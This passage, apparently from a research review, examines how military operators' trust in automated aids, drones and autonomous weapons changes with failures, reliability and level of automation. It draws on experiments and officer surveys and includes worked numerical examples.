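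Mayer also mentions virtual experiments by the US Army in which people micromanaged their drone swarms and kept losing to AI-controlled swarms. This could well be disuse, since the humans seem to have done worse by stepping in. However, Mayer's source is a news article, and the comparison he describes is between human and AI control, so it does not show whether the same people would have interfered less with a swarm that had less authority.

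The claim that higher automation makes operators more likely to abandon machines may combine several true statements. People who distrust a machine use it less, people lose trust when a machine makes mistakes, and many people dislike the idea of machines making grave decisions. But the claim also assumes that operators trust a machine less when its level of automation rises and its performance stays the same. The meta-analyses do not estimate this effect, and the drone experiments found little support for it.

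### Do findings from scripted automation apply to learning systems?

Most of the pooled experiments used software that followed fixed rules, or that the experimenters had programmed to be wrong at chosen moments. Konaev and colleagues, like Mayer, point out that far less research covers machines that learn. Konaev and colleagues think a machine's ability to learn could raise or lower trust, because people may defer to a system that seems sophisticated or hesitate to rely on one they can't understand.

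The effects of workload and defaults should apply to any software. We can be less sure that operators will learn how good the machine is from its record, because a learning system can change. Suppose an operator has seen the drone label 460 of 500 vehicles correctly, and an update then lowers its accuracy to 80 percent. An operator who gives every label equal weight will still estimate its accuracy at 90 percent after another 100 labels. The estimate will take about 700 labels after the update to fall to the operator's own accuracy of 85 percent, and by then the drone will have made about 35 more mistakes than the operator would have. An operator who gave more weight to recent labels would notice the change sooner, but would also be more likely to give up on a good drone after a bad run.

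Mayer notes that predictable behaviour builds trust in a machine but helps an enemy work out what it will do next. A force might therefore prefer drones that vary their manoeuvres to be less predictable. Operators who step in when they can't anticipate a machine would then have more reason to intervene. Scripted laboratory aids rarely involve this trade-off, so experiments with them may understate how often operators would intervene in combat.

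Explanations could help, but for a long time those who built them worked mostly apart from those who studied trust. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, observed that researchers who made AI easier to interpret rarely treated trust formally, so nobody could be sure how their methods would affect users' behavior.

Mayer discusses a philosophical argument by Roff and Danks that reliability and predictability are enough for trusting a tool, but that trusting something that acts on values and preferences requires more. If operators think this way, the same rise in automation level could reduce trust in a learning weapon more than in a scripted one. The pooled experiments did not compare the two kinds of machine at matched levels and reliability, so they can't test this.

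### Do findings from students apply to trained crews?

Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments. Fourteen used students, three used experts, and one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. The researchers found no sign that expertise changed the results, but three experiments are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

The evidence that Konaev and colleagues review suggests that experience can make professionals slower to take over from a machine, even though they have more skill to fall back on. In one flight simulation with 25 pilots, every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. The pilots also missed 55 percent of the problems that the automation failed to report, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice its failures. Long experience with reliable equipment may teach crews to stop checking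 it. Training can make people more alert to a machine's faults, but it can also make them so used to the machine that they rely on it too much.

An average can also hide differences between people. Konaev and colleagues describe an Army Research Laboratory study of simulated autonomous driving in which people fell into four groups by background, personality and first impressions, and the groups reacted differently to the automation.

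Differences in setting may limit how well experiments predict military operators' behaviour more than differences in participants do. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to a defence of research on levels of automation, doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. If they are right, a navy could not use more experiments on students to predict how a ship's crew will respond to a more automated combat system. Researchers would have to study crews at work and develop principles from those observations.

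Individual operators may not get to decide whether to abandon a machine. Konaev and colleagues point out that military safety procedures determine whether a unit can keep using a system after a malfunction. A crew may have to stop using a drone it trusts, or be ordered to keep using one it distrusts. The experiments in these meta-analyses leave out the chain of command, so they are better evidence about how one person responds to a machine than about whether a force keeps it in service.

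## When do operators stop using a machine after it fails?

A failure usually lowers operators' trust in a machine at once, but many keep using it. Their trust tends to recover if they keep seeing the machine work, although operators who stop using a failing machine can be slow to start again. Most experiments on failure kept the level of automation fixed, so they are better evidence of how failure affects reliance than of whether a higher level of automation worsens the effect.

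### Turning down an aid that does better

In the camouflaged-soldier task, Dzindolet and colleagues showed people the aid's answer to each slide only after they had given their own. People therefore saw every disagreement, apparently without learning who was right. That alone could discourage them from using a good aid. Suppose a person is right on 80 percent of slides, the aid is right on 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 slides in 100. A person who is sure of their own answers will count all 26 as the aid's mistakes and estimate its accuracy at 74 percent, below their own 80 percent.

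This can't be the whole explanation. At the end, the experimenters told some participants how many mistakes they and the aid had each made, and 81 percent of those who learned that the aid had done far better still chose to be paid for their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67 percent of students turned down an aid that had made half as many mistakes as they had over 200 trials. When participants in one of Dzindolet's experiments were asked to justify their choice, 23 percent wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

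Turning down the aid was disuse, but it cost little. The person in the example above would lose one correct answer in ten, which comes to 50 cents in cafeteria coupons, and some people might give that up to be judged on their own work.

People behaved differently when the aid answered first. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), the same group had 91 students look at 226 slides, with or without an aid that was right about 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. Students with an aid erred 27 percent of the time when the aid was wrong and 13 percent of the time when it was right. The researchers concluded that misuse was more common than disuse, whatever the aid's reliability.

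That comparison is less informative than it seems. People who take any notice of an aid will make some mistakes because of its wrong answers and avoid others because of its right ones, so their error rate will be higher when the aid is wrong than when it is right. The number of mistakes also depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose the two error rates stayed the same whatever the aid's reliability. In a set of 100 slides, people with the 90 percent aid would then make about 12 mistakes when it was right and 3 when it was wrong. With the 60 percent aid, the figures would be 8 and 11.

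Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to automation bias, since people can use an answer they have already seen as a shortcut. But participants also made a decision about each slide in one version and about the aid as a whole in the other. The same people could follow a drone's labels too readily during one mission and still vote to leave it behind on the next.

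In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and four colleagues studied how people's trust in an automated aid changes. People initially expected the aid to perform well, but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, people trusted it and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. An explanation can therefore keep people from abandoning a machine without helping them judge when they should.

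### How long the loss of trust lasts

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tracked trust through a failure in much finer detail. Forty people rode in a simulated car that drove itself along a highway. They could watch videos but were responsible for safety and could take over at any time, which is close to the veto level. On one drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Drivers rated their trust aloud eight times per drive.

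The drivers' trust fell by 31 percent after an early failure and 35 percent after a late one, but the difference was not significant. Individual drivers varied widely (the standard deviation was 27 points in the early group), so some probably lost almost no trust and others more than half. In the 20 drivers with early failures, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully before the end of the drive. These drivers also looked at the road more as soon as the car failed, and went back to their videos just as quickly.

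Ebinger and colleagues report the number of takeovers only for two earlier drives, which had no such failures. Drivers took over 3.3 times on average in the high-risk drive and 1.3 times in the low-risk one. This difference doesn't clearly show that operators intervene more when the stakes are higher. The high-risk drive had heavy rain and a threat to half of the participants' pay, but the car also swerved slightly towards the lane marking several times. Drivers may have taken over because of the bad steering, whatever the stakes. The high-risk drive also always came after the low-risk one.

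Robots can also regain people's confidence by succeeding. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people online videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. In some videos it fumbled the object, froze, picked up the wrong object or put it in the wrong place. After each video, participants bet money either on the robot or on a coin toss. Watching the robot succeed after a failure restored their view of its reliability, without any apology or explanation.

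These viewers saw the robot's later successes whichever way they had bet. The drivers also stayed in a car that mostly drove itself well. An operator who has switched a drone off doesn't see it succeed, so these experiments probably make recovery look easier than it is for people who have stopped using a machine.

### Why early and late failures are hard to compare

Researchers have disagreed about whether an early or a late failure damages trust more, which matters to a force deciding how to introduce a new machine. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with opposite results. The one that measured trust with a questionnaire at the end found late failures more damaging, while the one that added up changes in trust during the run found early failures more damaging.

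These methods can give different results for the same loss of trust. For example, in a hypothetical ten-minute run, an operator's trust starts at 6 out of 7, drops to 4 when the machine fails, and climbs back to 6 over the next four minutes.

| | Failure at minute 2 | Failure at minute 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the run | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Trust at the end | 6.0 | 4.5 |

The average makes the early failure look worse than the late one, because the run ends before most of the loss from the late failure can enter the average. On the final questionnaire, the late failure looks much worse, because the operator has had only a minute to recover. Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the ratings just before and just after each failure, and they found no effect of timing. With 20 drivers in each group, they could have missed a modest effect.

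### Leaving a failing robot and going back to it

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had participants take a real robot through a slalom course while doing other tasks. Participants could switch freely between an autonomous mode, in which the robot steered itself, and a shared mode, in which they drove and the robot only helped to avoid collisions. However, the workload was high enough that they needed the autonomous mode to finish on time. The experimenters made the robot turn the wrong way at times in the autonomous mode, and varied when in the run this happened.

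Drops in reliability changed participants' trust, as well as how often and when they switched modes. In their summary of the experiment, Chiou and colleagues report that participants took longer to return to autonomy after reliability improved than they had taken to leave it. The effect of poor reliability on trust also weakened over time. Desai and colleagues found that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance, so a low trust rating after a bad run may partly reflect how well operators think they drove.

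According to Dzindolet and colleagues, Lee and Moray's plant operators, by contrast, rarely switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control within a session, even after it failed. The slalom robot's mistakes may have been harder to ignore, since a robot that turns the wrong way at a gate needs correcting at once.

Waiting to return to a machine after it fails can be reasonable. Suppose the drone from the earlier examples, which normally labels 92 percent of vehicles correctly, drops to 50 percent and then recovers. The operator labels 85 percent correctly by hand. Relying on the drone while it is failing adds an average of 0.35 mistakes per vehicle, while labelling by hand after it recovers adds only 0.07. If the operator takes four vehicles to notice the failure and waits for 20 after the recovery before switching back, each delay adds an average of 1.4 mistakes. Waiting therefore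 does little harm when the machine is normally only a little better than the operator and its failures are severe, but the extra mistakes keep adding up if the operator never goes back.

Desai's group later tested the effect of giving operators feedback during the run. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that the feedback led operators to choose modes better, but also to switch modes more often and work harder. Their trust didn't change. An analyst who counted switches as a sign of distrust would have missed the improvement. Yanco also reports that early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from later ones. Her slides report that trust as the area under its curve, so some of the difference could come from the same distortion as in the table above.

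### What the 70 percent threshold measures

Military authors often cite a threshold of 70 percent reliability. This is an estimate of the reliability below which people perform worse with an aid than without one, not a measure of when they stop using it. It comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon of 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation, such as alarms and target detectors. They extracted 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one, and fitted a straight line relating the aid's reliability to the gain or loss in performance. The line crossed zero at about 70 percent.

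The threshold marks where aids stop helping performance, not where operators stop using them. Results below the threshold may even be evidence against abandonment. If people ignored every aid that made them worse, they would do about as well as they did without it. Below the threshold they did worse with an aid than without one, which suggests that they kept relying on bad aids. But checking a bad aid also takes time and attention, which could lower performance even without misuse.

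Nor does the threshold apply equally to every task. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, points out that it is an aggregate from a great variety of studies, and needs further testing before anyone applies it to finding targets. The operator's own skill is one reason why it should vary. If $e$ is an operator's error rate without the aid, and $d$ and $m$ are again the rates of disuse and misuse, the aid improves performance only if its reliability is above

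$$r^* = \frac{m-e}{m-d}.$$

The rates from the soldier-spotting slides give $m$ = 0.27 and $d$ = 0.13. An operator who is wrong on 17 percent of slides without help would have a threshold of about 71 percent, close to the published figure. The threshold falls to 50 percent for an operator who is wrong on 20 percent of slides and rises to 86 percent for one who is wrong on 15 percent. A commander who switches off every aid below 70 percent would therefore take useful help away from some operators and leave others with an aid that makes them worse.

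### Trained operators with 70 and 90 percent aids

Two US Army experiments compared machines that were 70 and 90 percent reliable. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues put 22 qualified operators of Gray Eagle and Shadow drones in the Army's simulator. During an hour-long mission, the operators searched for an important target in a crowded area while testing an aid that reported the locations of enemy armoured vehicles. False alarms made up 10 percent of the reports for half of the operators and 30 percent for the rest.

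Neither of two trust questionnaires showed a significant difference between the groups. (For one of them, the report gives a test statistic of 3.0, but the p-value of 0.77 would fit a statistic of 0.30.) Wilson and colleagues had expected a large effect, about one standard deviation, and found less than a fifth of that. The pandemic had left them with 22 operators instead of the planned 34, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

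Operators could tell the two aids apart to some extent. Those with the better aid rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when unsure. However, these results come from two individual questions, and picking out single questions makes a chance difference more likely. The gap in trust was also widest among the most tired operators, but dividing 22 people by both aid and tiredness leaves an average of fewer than four per group.

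The experiment provides little evidence about abandonment. Wilson and colleagues recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's reports, but give no comparison between the groups. The operators also had orders to verify every report, which someone who distrusted the aid would have done anyway.

In the other experiment, by Ranes and colleagues, the type of task affected aviators' use of the automation far more than its reliability did. Across 68 trials, aviators on their own initiative handed resource management to the automation in 59 and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They seem to have used the automation where the work was continuous.

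The aviators may not have noticed the difference in reliability. The researchers lowered it by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets, which is less obvious than a car swerving out of its lane. Since aviators generally scored higher the longer they used the automation, leaving it on may have been the right choice even at 70 percent reliability.

### One bad drone among several

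More automation lets one person supervise more machines, so a failure in one could lead that person to stop using the others too. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, tested for it with 161 students who each supervised four simulated drones. The drones labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly, and the students could check a photograph or accept the label without looking. Some students had four drones that were always right, while others had one that was right only 70 percent of the time.

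Students who had no information about the drones' accuracy trusted the bad drone about as much as the three good ones and checked its labels about as often. Shaw takes this as a sign that they trusted the drones as a single system. They may also have failed to work out which drone was at fault, because they received no feedback and didn't have to look at the photographs. Students who knew each drone's accuracy and got feedback after every answer matched their trust to that accuracy much better, but this did little to improve their performance.

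Suppose each of the four drones handles a quarter of the vehicles, and the operator alone would label 85 percent correctly. Switching off only the bad drone gives about 96 percent correct labels, keeping all four gives about 93 percent, and switching off all four gives 85 percent. An operator who can't tell which drone is failing therefore gets more correct labels by keeping all four than by switching them all off.

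Fighter pilots seem to have judged each drone separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which 13 experienced pilots monitored four simulated drones at a time from a realistic cockpit. In four of the six scenarios, one drone made errors, but the pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly. Giving the drones different names and suggested capabilities made no clear difference.

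Lyons suggests that theories like this one need testing on real operators, and the contrast with the students supports him. But the pilots differed from the students in more than expertise. They had instructions to watch every drone for errors and report anything unusual, so identifying the faulty one was their job. With only 13 pilots, the study could also have missed a moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons warns against relying on a single small study.

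The kind of machine may also matter. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, had people search a building for threats and casualties with two helpers, which they believed were two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. The reliability of one helper affected how much people trusted and relied on the other, but the size and direction of the effect depended on what the helpers were. Ross also found that after an obvious mistake, people were less likely to agree with a human helper than with a robot that had made the same mistake. Algorithm aversion predicts the opposite, so operators are not always less forgiving of a machine than of a colleague.

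### Do failures do more damage at a higher level?

Experiments on adaptable automation come closer to this question, because operators who lose trust in a machine can lower its level of automation without switching it off. In one such experiment, *System reliability, performance and trust in adaptable automation* (Chavaillaz, Wastell and Sauer, 2016), 39 participants managed a simulated cabin air system and could choose among five levels of automation. An aid diagnosed faults correctly 100, 80 or 60 percent of the time, depending on the group. It had worked perfectly throughout training, so participants in the 80 and 60 percent groups did not see it make mistakes until afterwards.

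Participants trusted the less reliable aids less but did not rely on them less. If failures drove people away from higher levels of automation, those with the 60 percent aid should have moved to lower ones. The groups had only about 13 people each, so the experiment might have missed a small shift. Staying with a poor aid may also have been sensible, since a fault with a wrong diagnosis that the operator can check may still take less time to handle than a fault with no diagnosis.

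Because participants chose their own levels of automation, the experiment can't show whether the same failure does more harm at a higher level. People who choose a high level may already be more forgiving of machines. The breakdown experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled assigned people to levels, but didn't let them choose whether to keep using the machine.

Experimenters who compared advice with veto directly, using equally reliable drones, would get much better evidence about the level of automation if they pointed out the wrong labels. Both groups would then be reacting to the same mistakes when they decided whether to give up on the drone. Otherwise, operators with a veto would probably see fewer of the mistakes, and might keep the drone only because they didn't know it had failed.

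## Do soldiers say they trust fully autonomous systems less, and do their answers predict what they do?

Senior US officers say they trust fully autonomous systems a little less than systems that share control with a human. They also say they trust manually operated systems less than shared-control ones, so their trust does not simply fall as automation increases. Such answers also poorly predict what people do with a machine.

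### Rating imaginary weapons

The most direct evidence on what officers say comes from a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people judge invented products whose features vary at random. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw future generals and admirals. Each officer imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy, then rated nine versions of it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The versions differed in nine features, including the machine's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died, how many soldiers it saved, and who regulated its use.

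Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 usable ratings, according to Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He calls the officers a convenience sample, so they do not represent the US military as a whole.

Randomizing the features separates autonomy from capability, which tend to rise together in real weapons. The fully autonomous systems were on average as precise as the others and killed as many civilians. A difference in trust must therefore come from the autonomy itself, or from something officers assumed about autonomous systems that the description left out.

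Lushenko rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the midpoint between distrust and trust. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 and systems with mixed control averaged 0.68. Manually operated systems fell in between and differed significantly from both. On the original five-point scale, the gap between full autonomy and mixed control is about a third of a point.

The officers' average trust in full autonomy was 0.59, which is above the midpoint, so they did not distrust it on average, but they preferred to have a human involved. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Trust dropped somewhere between mixed control and full autonomy. Mixed control covers a wide range, so the experiment can't show whether officers would trust a machine less if it went from needing a human's consent to acting unless a human vetoed it.

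### Autonomy, precision and civilian deaths

Officers cared about other features at least as much. The table shows how much the average rating changed when one feature changed and the others varied at random.

| Change in the system | Change in trust (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy instead of mixed control | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| The highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
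| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust more than three times as much as full autonomy did, and the systems that killed the most civilians were the only ones in these comparisons that officers distrusted on average (0.47). But the size of each effect depends on how far apart the researcher sets the options. According to one officer's comment, the highest death toll was 1,000 to 2,000, compared with 0 to 2. If the highest toll had been 20, civilian deaths might have mattered no more than autonomy.

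If the effects of autonomy and precision add together, officers would rate a fully autonomous system with maximum precision about 0.02 higher than a mixed-control system with moderate precision. A force that makes a machine both more automated and more precise might therefore see no fall in stated trust, even though its officers would have preferred the more precise machine with a human in control.

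That trade-off may not hold for lethal systems. Lushenko estimates that combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". This evidence fits the research on moral decisions better than the idea that officers dislike automation in general. Officers seem to object most when a machine decides alone whether to kill, and much less when it relays messages or gathers intelligence.

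The ratings are fairly consistent. When Lushenko showed officers the same scenario before and after the nine others, their two answers agreed 87 percent of the time. But some random combinations made little sense, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Officers also rated each machine after learning the outcome of using it, including the number of deaths, which an operator doesn't know when deciding whether to rely on a machine.

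Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the scenario described a technology that Army forces use in a war, on the ground, in the air or in space. His earlier summary also describes the survey as one about machines on the battlefield. The survey is therefore more relevant to drones and weapons than the paper's title suggests. Nobody in the experiment used, overrode or switched off a machine. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but he measured it with a rating.

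### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

Officers may also approve machines they distrust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a second experiment at the same two colleges in the same month. Four groups of officers each read about a different kind of AI, used for either battlefield or strategic decisions under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a description without these details. All the officers rated how much they trusted and how much they supported the technology.

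Compared with the fifth group, officers' trust was 18.8 percent lower when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and 10.5 percent lower when it helped with them under human oversight. Human oversight therefore seems to have avoided a little under half of this drop in trust. Battlefield AI under machine oversight is more relevant here because it is the closest of the four kinds to an autonomous weapon. Officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it, and more than they supported any of the other three kinds.

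Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a form of warfare that goes against their preferences. They may also be judging risk sensibly, since an officer can doubt that a weapon will work as expected and still want it if the enemy has one or the alternative is to send soldiers. In either case, a low trust rating does not mean that the officer would refuse the weapon.

The people who approve a machine often don't operate it, and they may trust it more or less than those who do. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 students training to become officers in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. He reports for the Modern War Institute that they trusted AI-enabled technologies more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly when the machine contributed most to the mission. If the students behave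 as they answered, a force that surveys only its senior officers could expect operators to use machines too little and then find that they rely on them too much.

### Trusting the machine and trusting the person behind it

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of the US public that varied how much a military system did by itself. Moving from full human control to full machine autonomy had little effect on people's trust in the system's reliability, but it reduced what the researchers call interpersonal trust, which resembles the trust people place in one another.

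This may help explain the officers' ratings. Lushenko's single question did not separate the two kinds of trust, so an officer who gave a fully autonomous system a low score may have expected it to hit the right target as often as any other system, but disliked having no person to answer for the result. The difference matters for abandonment because an operator who doubts a machine's reliability has a reason to check its output, while one who objects to having no human responsible gains little by checking and may prefer not to deploy the machine at all. However, Zwald and colleagues surveyed civilians, and officers who have used faulty equipment may be more sceptical about reliability.

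When the drone had more autonomy, people also blamed its operator less for a mistake that killed civilians. If commanders and courts judge the same way, operators have less reason to abandon a highly automated machine for fear of being blamed for its decisions. But commanders may judge differently, and an operator's career depends more on them than on the public.

Surveys in other countries have mostly measured support instead of trust. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons similarly in all four countries, and the type of enemy, a terrorist group or an aggressive state, made no significant difference. Lushenko cites an earlier study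 by three of the same researchers in which Americans' approval of these weapons fell most when the weapons were prone to misidentify targets. Both the public and the officers seem to care a great deal about how often a weapon makes mistakes.

### The argument over whether troops trust drones

The idea that soldiers distrust uncrewed machines is probably best known from a survey by Macdonald and Schneider. In 2014 and early 2015, they questioned about 450 US joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help them locate targets. Almost 90 percent said they would prefer a crewed aircraft to an uncrewed one in scenarios where the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. Macdonald and Schneider concluded that ground troops wanted a pilot who shared their danger.

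The drones in the survey were Predators and Reapers, which human crews fly remotely. A controller speaks by radio to a person whether the aircraft is a drone or has a pilot aboard, and the main difference is where that person sits. The finding is therefore not about the level of automation. A fully autonomous aircraft might provoke more distrust, or less if it responded faster, but the survey did not include one as a choice.

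Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, define confidence as the belief that a drone can complete a mission and trust as the willingness to use it for one. Their "trust" is closer to what Lee and See call an intention. The intention someone forms while answering a questionnaire may be very different from the one they would form during a firefight.

If unfamiliarity caused the preference for crewed aircraft, controllers who had worked with drones should have been less likely to share it. Macdonald and Schneider found only hints of this. On average, respondents had directed drones in 20 percent of their controls. Those with above-average drone experience were slightly more favourable to drones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.308). Preference for drones was twice as high among those who had more contact with drone crews before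 a mission, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.115). Controllers had met the crew face to face before only 6 percent of their drone missions, compared with 12 percent of their missions with crewed aircraft.

Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, think inexperience explains the results, because few controllers outside special operations had worked with armed drones before about 2010. They also suggest the preference was mistaken. They found one documented case of a drone hitting US troops by mistake in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft.

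We can learn little from that count without knowing how many strikes each kind of aircraft made, and Askonas and Howard acknowledge that the comparison is inexact. If drones carried out 7 percent of strikes and were as likely as crewed aircraft to hit friendly troops, we would expect about three drone incidents for every 36 with crewed aircraft, and seeing only one would not be very surprising. So the record gives no sign that drones were more dangerous to friendly troops, but it doesn't establish that they were safer. The controllers' preference for crewed aircraft may have been a case of disuse, or they may have lost nothing by it.

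In a reply, the think tank CNAS (2018) accepts that drone crews could see only a narrow part of the battlefield, which is a problem when friendly and enemy troops are close together. It argues that better drones would resolve many of the troops' concerns. If so, the controllers were responding to what the drones of 2014 could do, and their preference should fade as the equipment improves.

### What controllers did with the drones

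The most detailed objection came from nine military authors, most of them drone pilots. In *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) compared the survey with what controllers had done in the war against the Islamic State. They argue that if trust means willingness to use a weapon, then controllers trusted drones, because they used them often and very close to friendly troops. In Sirte, Libya, over 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to risk injuring those troops.

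The 70 percent figure is compatible with the survey, in which almost 90 percent preferred crewed aircraft in such situations, because it is the share of drone strikes that were danger close. In a made-up campaign, controllers call for 1,000 danger-close strikes and give 900 of them to crewed aircraft, in line with the survey. Drones carry out the other 100, plus 40 strikes farther from friendly troops, so 100 of the 140 drone strikes, or 71 percent, are danger close. To find out whether controllers avoided drones when troops were in danger, we would need the share of danger-close strikes that went to drones, preferably counting only those where both kinds of aircraft were available.

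Other figures in the article are more informative. Around Manbij, in Syria, drones fired more than 300 missiles and carried out about 40 percent of the coalition's strikes. Across the wider region, their share of US Air Force strikes rose from about 7 percent in 2015 to 9 percent in 2016, although more crewed fighters had arrived by then. Anderson and colleagues argue that if controllers had tolerated drones only because nothing else was available, the drones' share should have levelled off or fallen.

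The pattern suggests that controllers chose aircraft to suit the job. Drones were useful in cities because they carried small missiles and could circle for hours, while fighter jets could bring heavier bombs more quickly. If so, a controller could truthfully say that crewed aircraft felt safer and still call for a Reaper drone to hit a single combatant in an alley. But use is an imperfect measure of trust too. A unit under attack takes whatever aircraft is overhead, and the figures don't show what controllers would have chosen if every option had been available.

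The critics also found weaknesses in the sample. Fires observers are not qualified to direct air strikes, and about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft, who might favour such aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider recruited people through earlier respondents, which tends to produce groups of like-minded acquaintances. They accept that their results reflect only one period. Controllers' opinions may have changed between the survey and the fighting that Anderson and colleagues describe.

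### Soldiers who have tried the machines

More recent surveys have asked soldiers directly about autonomous weapons. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on four questionnaires given after field exercises or online. More than 130 soldiers, most of them American, completed at least one. In the longest set of written answers, from 88 people, some rejected lethal autonomous weapons entirely, while others would let AI identify, target and engage the enemy by itself. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for tasks that don't kill, such as surveillance.

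An average trust rating would not show this range. Even if the average is high, a platoon leader who refuses outright to use the weapon has abandoned it before anyone sees it make a mistake.

Many of the soldiers' worries were about battery life, bad weather, lost network connections and breakdowns, not the machine's authority. Mezzacappa and colleagues point out that soldiers judge a whole weapon and not just its autonomy. If an army gave a drone more authority but left its battery life unchanged, soldiers could therefore stop carrying it because of the battery, and a questionnaire about autonomy would not reveal why. Some soldiers also expected that they would need to stay close to an AI weapon and watch it more carefully than usual. If they did so in practice, they would keep the machine switched on, but it would save much less labour than intended.

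The soldiers' standards for accuracy varied with how the researchers asked. In written answers, they wanted AI to tell friend from foe correctly at least 90 percent of the time, and some demanded perfect identification of friendly forces and civilians. But when 22 soldiers said how confident the AI would have to be before they acted on its report, the average was between 70 and 80 percent. An AI whose stated confidence is accurate would be wrong about one in four of the targets it reports with 75 percent confidence. The two standards may be compatible, because the second question covered every phase of an attack, and a soldier can reasonably turn a camera towards a target on weaker evidence than they would need to fire. The figures are rough because so few soldiers took part, but a soldier who demands near-perfect accuracy will not necessarily ignore a less accurate machine.

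Mezzacappa and colleagues warn that some of their questions invited abstract speculation, and that they didn't distinguish clearly enough between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems. They recommend asking soldiers about specific weapons they have used.

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events at which 114 soldiers used, watched or planned with armed drones and four-legged robots. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and because of a fault in the armed robot, only four of six soldiers could aim its weapon accurately and finish a round of practice. A measure of how long soldiers used these machines would have shown very low use, whatever the soldiers thought of them.

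The project also showed how hard it is to write a good trust questionnaire for soldiers. The researchers wrote new questions about combat, such as whether a soldier would prefer the machine or a human comrade to provide covering fire. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer in similar ways. The questions fell into four groups, three of which were about following the plan, danger, and comparison with a human soldier. If all the questions had measured trust, the positive ones should have had scores with the same sign, but in the fourth group, apparently positive questions about trust had negative scores. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire may not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

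There is less evidence from other countries' forces. Lushenko cites research by Miron and colleagues on senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, who weighed largely the same considerations as the Americans when judging military AI. He also mentions studies of Australian and Korean soldiers, but says they were more descriptive than experimental and did not specifically address trust in working with machines. None of this research tracked whether the people who trusted autonomy least were the first to abandon it.

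### Aviators whose ratings did not predict their choices

Ranes and colleagues compared trust ratings with behaviour in an experiment with 17 US Army aviators, who averaged 39 years of age and nearly 2,200 flight hours. The aviators could hand any of their four tasks (monitoring aircraft systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources) to automation. If their performance on a task dropped too far, a prompt suggested that they hand it over.

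The aviators answered six questions about their general attitude to automation before they started, and completed the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues after every trial. Those who generally trusted automation more also trusted this automation more (p = 0.047). But neither set of answers predicted whether they switched the automation on themselves, whether they accepted a prompt or how long they left it running. Aviators who said they often used automated technology also didn't use it more in the experiment.

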